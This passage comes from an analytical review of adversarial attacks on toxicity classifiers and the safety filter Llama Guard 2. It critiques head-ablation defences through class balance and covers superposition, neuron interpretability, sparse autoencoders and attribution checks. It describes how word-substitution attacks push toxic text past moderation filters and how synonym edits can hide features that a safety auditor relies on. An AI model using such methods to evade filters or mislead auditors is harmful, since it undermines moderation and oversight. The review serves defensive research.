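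4. Zero each head again, this time on the successfully attacked texts. A head is vulnerable if the loss falls.
5. Keep the most vulnerable heads switched off and measure accuracy.

The classifiers got almost none of the attacked texts right before step 5, so the gains below are close to the accuracy they reached.

| Classifier | Most crucial head | Accuracy lost on unaltered texts without it (points) | Most vulnerable head | Gain on attacked texts without it (points) | Gain without five heads (points) |
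|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | Layer 9, head 5 | 5.0 | Layer 9, head 5 | 50.5 | 84.9 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | Layer 6, head 1 | 11.6 | Layer 6, head 1 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | Layer 11, head 2 | 0.6 | Layer 9, head 5 | 23.6 | 34.1 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | Layer 4, head 1 | 0.5 | Layer 6, head 1 | 23.5 | 38.9 |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga checked whether the heads were peculiar to the texts used to find them by choosing heads on one half of the attacked texts and testing them on the other half. Accuracy differed by less than one point from the result on the full set. For each type of network, the same head was the most vulnerable on both datasets. They attribute this to the architecture, but shared pretrained weights may be the simpler explanation, since the two BERT classifiers started from the same weights, as did the two RoBERTa classifiers.

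### The class balance of the attacked texts

On Jigsaw, the most vulnerable head was also the most crucial one. If this head helps detect toxicity, switching it off makes the classifier answer "non-toxic" more often, which was the correct answer for most of the attacked comments. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments (7.9%) were toxic. Even if all 583 were among the 2,415 successful attacks on RoBERTa, they would make up only 24% of them. A program that always answered "non-toxic" would therefore get at least 76% of the attacked comments right, more than RoBERTa did with the head switched off. For BERT, the figure would be at least 88%.

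A shift in the decision threshold would have a similar effect. Suppose a classifier answers "toxic" when its log-odds for that label are above 0. An attack leaves 92 non-toxic comments at +0.5 and 8 toxic ones at −0.5, so every answer is wrong. Subtracting 1 from every score moves the non-toxic comments to −0.5, where they are classified correctly, and the toxic ones to −1.5, where they are still misclassified. Accuracy rises from zero to 92%, although the classifier still responds to the same words in the same way.

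The shift may also seem to do little harm on unaltered comments if few of them are toxic. If it makes the classifier miss an extra 10% of the toxic comments, accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points when 8% of the comments are toxic, but by 5 points when half are.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga provide the data to check this. They zeroed the two most vulnerable heads and varied the share of toxic texts in the test from 10% to 90%. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, the gain on attacked comments fell from 87.06 points to 9.90. Since overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on each class, these two figures are enough to estimate the gain for non-toxic comments, a, and for toxic ones, b:

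0.9a + 0.1b = 87.06, 0.1a + 0.9b = 9.90.

The solution is a = 96.7 and b = 0.3. It predicts a gain of 48.5 points when half the comments are toxic, and the measured gain was 48.56. The same calculation for all four classifiers gives the following changes in accuracy, in points.

| Classifier | Attacked, non-toxic | Attacked, toxic | Unaltered, non-toxic | Unaltered, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | +74 | 0 | +1 | −21 |
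| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | +97 | 0 | +3 | −41 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | +34 | +13 | +1 | −2 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | +26 | +40 | −3 | +1 |

On Jigsaw, zeroing the heads corrected the classification of most attacked non-toxic comments but almost none of the attacked toxic ones, as a threshold shift would. It also made RoBERTa miss 41 more of every 100 unaltered toxic comments. The paper reports a loss of at most 0.6 points, but that figure comes from a test set in which toxic comments were rare. Zeroing the heads would be a poor defence, because people who attack a moderation filter usually want toxic text to pass as harmless.

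Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude from the sweep that the Jigsaw heads selectively detect toxicity. This conclusion weakens the case that the heads are especially vulnerable to attack. When most of the attacked comments are non-toxic ones that the classifier labels toxic, removing any part of the classifier that raises the toxicity score will lower the loss, whether or not the attack acted on that part.

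Class balance may also explain a result in their comparison with adversarial training. After one pass through the training data, adversarially trained RoBERTa classified 69.0% of the attacked Jigsaw comments correctly. After a second pass, it classified only 12.4% correctly, though its accuracy on unaltered comments changed by only 1.4 points. They attribute the drop to the network's dependence on the crucial head, but a classifier that had only become more likely to label comments "toxic" would show the same drop.

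The smaller gains on ToxiGen are better evidence, because accuracy rose on both classes of attacked text, and a threshold shift can raise it on only one. Zeroing the heads must therefore have undone some of the attack's effect. It's less clear that these heads carry a particular fragile feature, since Wang, Xiong and He found that even random synonym swaps can undo many attacks. Disturbing the network elsewhere by a similar amount would be a useful control. On ToxiGen, training on attacked texts raised RoBERTa's accuracy on them to 58.9%, compared with 29.8% for zeroing two heads.

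### Llama Guard 2

Furniturewala and Zubiaga repeated the procedure on the safety filter Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters and 1,024 heads. On 1,000 attacked ToxiGen texts, zeroing one head in layer 1 raised accuracy from 3.3% to 40.6%. None of the ten most vulnerable heads was among the ten most crucial on unaltered texts. Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that the model uses separate representations for ordinary detection and for the features the attack exploits.

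The vulnerable and crucial heads are only partly separated by layer. Five of the ten vulnerable heads were in the first two layers, but four were in layers 12 to 14, where some of the crucial heads also were. The two rankings also measure different things, and a head can be vulnerable without being useful on normal text.

The study did not measure how much accuracy on unaltered texts falls when the vulnerable heads are switched off. The ranking of crucial heads gives a loose limit on this drop, because switching off any single head outside the top ten raised the loss by no more than 0.08, but the ranking does not cover switching off several heads at once.

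Class balance could also matter. The attack succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 texts. If half of the 2,000 were toxic, each class supplied at least 609 of the successes, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right on at least 38% of them, which is close to the 40.6%. The model probably misclassified some of the 1,609 texts before the attack, since the attack's 80.5% success rate is higher than the model's 69.2% accuracy on unaltered texts.

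### Superposition

Zeroing a head can help show where an attack acts, but not why the network is vulnerable there. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more internal features than it has dimensions. An internal feature is a concept that the network represents as a direction in its list of numbers. A list of 768 numbers has room for only 768 perpendicular directions. A network can represent more features if their directions overlap, but then activating one feature also slightly activates or suppresses others, an effect called interference.

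If feature i has direction vᵢ (of length 1) and activation aᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ).

Interference is the sum of the effects of overlapping features. It is usually small because only a few features are active in any one input, but an adversary can activate many overlapping features at once so that their small effects add up.

For example, suppose a network has only two numbers to represent four classes. It represents A as (1, 0), B as (0, 1), C as (−1, 0) and D as (0, −1). An input with 1.0 of evidence for A and 0.8 for B becomes (1.0, 0.8), and the network correctly outputs A. If an adversary adds 0.3 of evidence for C, the input becomes (0.7, 0.8) and the network outputs B, although A still has the most evidence. With four numbers, C could have its own direction, and the addition would not affect the scores for A and B.

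In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on tasks where each input number counts as evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the largest total. They could therefore calculate the correct label after every edit, which nobody can do for a film review.

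They also derived the best attack. Let W be the matrix that compresses the input x, and let wⱼ and wₖ be the directions the network uses to score classes j and k. An edit δ changes the gap between the scores by

(wₖ − wⱼ) · Wδ.

Among edits of a given length, the one that most raises class k's score relative to class j's is proportional to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ). These networks compress the evidence for each class i roughly along wᵢ, so the edit changes that evidence in proportion to wᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ). If the class directions are all perpendicular, only the evidence for j and k changes, but if they overlap, the edit also changes evidence for classes that seem irrelevant.

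Attacks found by gradient search matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random directions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial example in 1,000 attempts. This result is the main evidence that the vulnerability doesn't require non-robust features in the data, because the task was the same and only the amount of compression differed.

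The account offers another reason why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently when the inputs were uncorrelated, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence for neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% transferred. So two classifiers can share a weakness because their training data led them to arrange their features alike, even if neither has learned a fragile pattern that predicts the label.

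### Tests on toy models and images

Gorton and Lewis had made a related argument in August 2025, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then approximately reconstructs them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often the features were active, since rarer features allow more of it. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to attack, except for a temporary dip in vulnerability when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. They also found that adversarial training reduced superposition. Features overlapped about twice as much in an ordinary network as in an adversarially trained one.

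This toy network reconstructs its input and has no labels, so an attack increases the reconstruction error rather than changing a classification. Changing how often features are active also changes the inputs on which the attack is tested. Gorton and Lewis think this should make them underestimate the effect, and the adversarially trained networks showed the same trend.

They could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions using an indirect measure. The more robust versions appeared to have less superposition. Adversarial training may therefore reduce superposition in a real network, but the comparison does not show that reducing superposition would make the network robust. They also offer an explanation of the relabelling experiment but do not test it.

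Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer just before the output in image classifiers, then predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten, one for each class. But narrowing the layer to two dimensions reduced normal accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. They also found strong correlations without a narrow layer when training pushed the network to use few of its dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

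None of these experiments used text, and the test on the output layer would not carry over easily to text classifiers. A sentiment classifier built on BERT has two classes and 768 dimensions, so the class directions need not overlap. Any harmful interference would have to occur in earlier layers, among the thousands of words and concepts that the network represents. To test for it, researchers would first have to identify those internal features.

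One way to separate the two explanations in text is to check whether effective triggers are associated with the label in the training data. If superposition were the main cause, some should have no such association. On SNLI, most of the triggers found by Wallace and colleagues had unusually high PMI with the label they produced, so superposition isn't needed to explain them. Triggers that word counts cannot predict would be better candidates for superposition, though they could also have other causes, such as pretraining.

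### How mixed the neurons are

Several studies from late 2026 dispute the view that individual neurons in language models respond to unrelated things, which had helped make superposition a popular idea. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting positive and negative activations separately. He argues that much apparent mixing is ordinary generalisation. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations.

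In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap measured both what activates neurons and what the neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron activates in two unrelated contexts, prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and prompts asking who wrote the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the name "John" in both.

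*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable units. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. The share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest. Each neuron may therefore be easy to describe even though the whole computation involves a great many of them.

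These findings weaken one argument for superposition, but they don't rule out interference. BERT has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons, or 36,864 neurons, which all add their outputs to 768-dimensional vectors. Even if every neuron had a single function, those outputs could not all be perpendicular to one another. The studies also concern how neurons usually behave, while an attack depends on unusual combinations. The most relevant test would be to attack a text classifier with synonym swaps and check whether the altered words activate neurons that are unrelated to the label but whose outputs overlap with the label's direction.

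Single neurons could also help find suspicious features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons or directions do mix concepts, a second network can try to separate them. A sparse autoencoder takes a network's internal list of numbers h, converts it to a much longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero, and then reconstructs the original:

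f = φ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂ ≈ h,

where training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂, and φ keeps only some of the entries. Each entry of f is an internal feature. Researchers give it a name by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, September 2026) presents a tool for reading a classifier's internal features with a sparse autoencoder. The main example is a BERT classifier trained on AG News. The autoencoder turned each token's 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which only eight could be active at once. One feature responded to sports statistics, and nearly all the stories that activated it were sports stories that BERT had classified correctly.

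Since nobody can inspect thousands of features, the tool ranks them by the classifier's predictions and errors. To study science stories that BERT misclassifies as business news, for example, a user can rank features by how common this error is among the stories that activate them. A high rank doesn't show that the feature caused the error. A feature that responds to company names might rank highly because stories about technology companies are hard to classify, even if the names didn't affect BERT's predictions. To test whether a feature caused the error, researchers would have to change the feature and see whether the prediction changed.

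Five doctoral students who work on interpretability tried the tool for half an hour each. They generally liked it, but found some features impossible to interpret or to activate with their own test sentences. The tool showed only a few words around each active token, so they couldn't always tell whether the classifier or the dataset's label was wrong.

### Checks on the internal features

An autoencoder can help find non-robust features only if the features it lists do not change arbitrarily when someone replaces a word with a synonym. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested this on five language models. They made three kinds of edit: replacing one content word with a WordNet synonym, replacing all the content words before a target word, and having a language model rephrase the sentence. They compared the 20 most active features before and after each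 edit using the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. The table gives this index for the sparse autoencoders, averaged over layers.

| Language model | One synonym | All content words | Rephrased sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
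| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

If two lists of 20 features share s features, the index is s/(40 − s). A value of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 remain, and 0.78 means that 17 or 18 do. Substituting a single synonym can therefore replace nearly half the list for GPT-2 but changes only two or three entries for Gemma 2.

The autoencoders may not be the cause of all of this. One model changed its next-word prediction after 21% of the single-word edits, so some of its internal features should have changed too. Chiang and Lee also found that WordNet synonyms often belong to the wrong sense of a word, and a correct description should change when the meaning does. Ladner and Althoff retrained one autoencoder to reconstruct GPT-2's internal numbers accurately even for altered inputs. This reduced their upper bound on the error by about 90%, but there were still only two or three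 of the top 20 features that they could guarantee would remain.

Their most striking example is a request to culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Four biology features disappeared from the top of the list, which could mislead a safety auditor who relied on it. However, they found this result by searching among points between the internal representations of sentences with different synonyms, and such a point need not correspond to any real sentence. The table is better evidence of how the features respond to actual edits.

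A stable feature may have no effect on the model's output. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attribution scores with the effects of directly changing internal features. They passed SST-2 reviews through GPT-2 and an autoencoder with 32,768 features, and trained small classifiers to predict sentiment from those features. They then scored the features with SHAP (which approximates Shapley values), integrated gradients, and a simpler gradient method.

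For the causal test, they increased one feature at a time, converted the result back into GPT-2's internal numbers, and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. In the tests with a small neural classifier, the attribution methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the causal effect were only 0.20 to 0.28, and those with its direction were between −0.16 and −0.03, none statistically significant. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that a feature matters.

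The attributions explain the small classifiers, but the causal test measures GPT-2's choice of the next word. A feature may matter to one and not the other, so the low correlations don't show that the attributions are wrong about the classifiers. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this test because they wanted to know whether the features matter to the language model itself. For a BERT sentiment classifier, researchers could avoid this mismatch by changing a feature and measuring the effect on the classifier's own prediction.

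Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested 100 pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, the attributions distinguished the affected features from others fairly well, scoring 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they removed the only sentiment word, the score was 0.52, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that removing a word changes many features, each by too little to detect. If so, a researcher who switches off one feature and sees no effect cannot conclude that the network ignores the pattern.

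Internal explanations also need to be compared with explanations of a network that has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show a response to pictures of people because the analysts had not corrected for the number of tests. The researchers recommend testing each finding against a specific alternative. For the Jigsaw heads, the alternative would be an unmodified classifier with its threshold raised until it missed the same share of unaltered toxic comments as the classifier with those heads switched off. For a suspected non-robust feature in an autoencoder, it would be a set of other features that are active equally often and whose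 removal changes the classifier's output on unaltered texts by the same amount. If removing the suspected feature blocked more label-preserving attacks in both classes than removing the others did, that would be evidence that the attacks relied on that feature.
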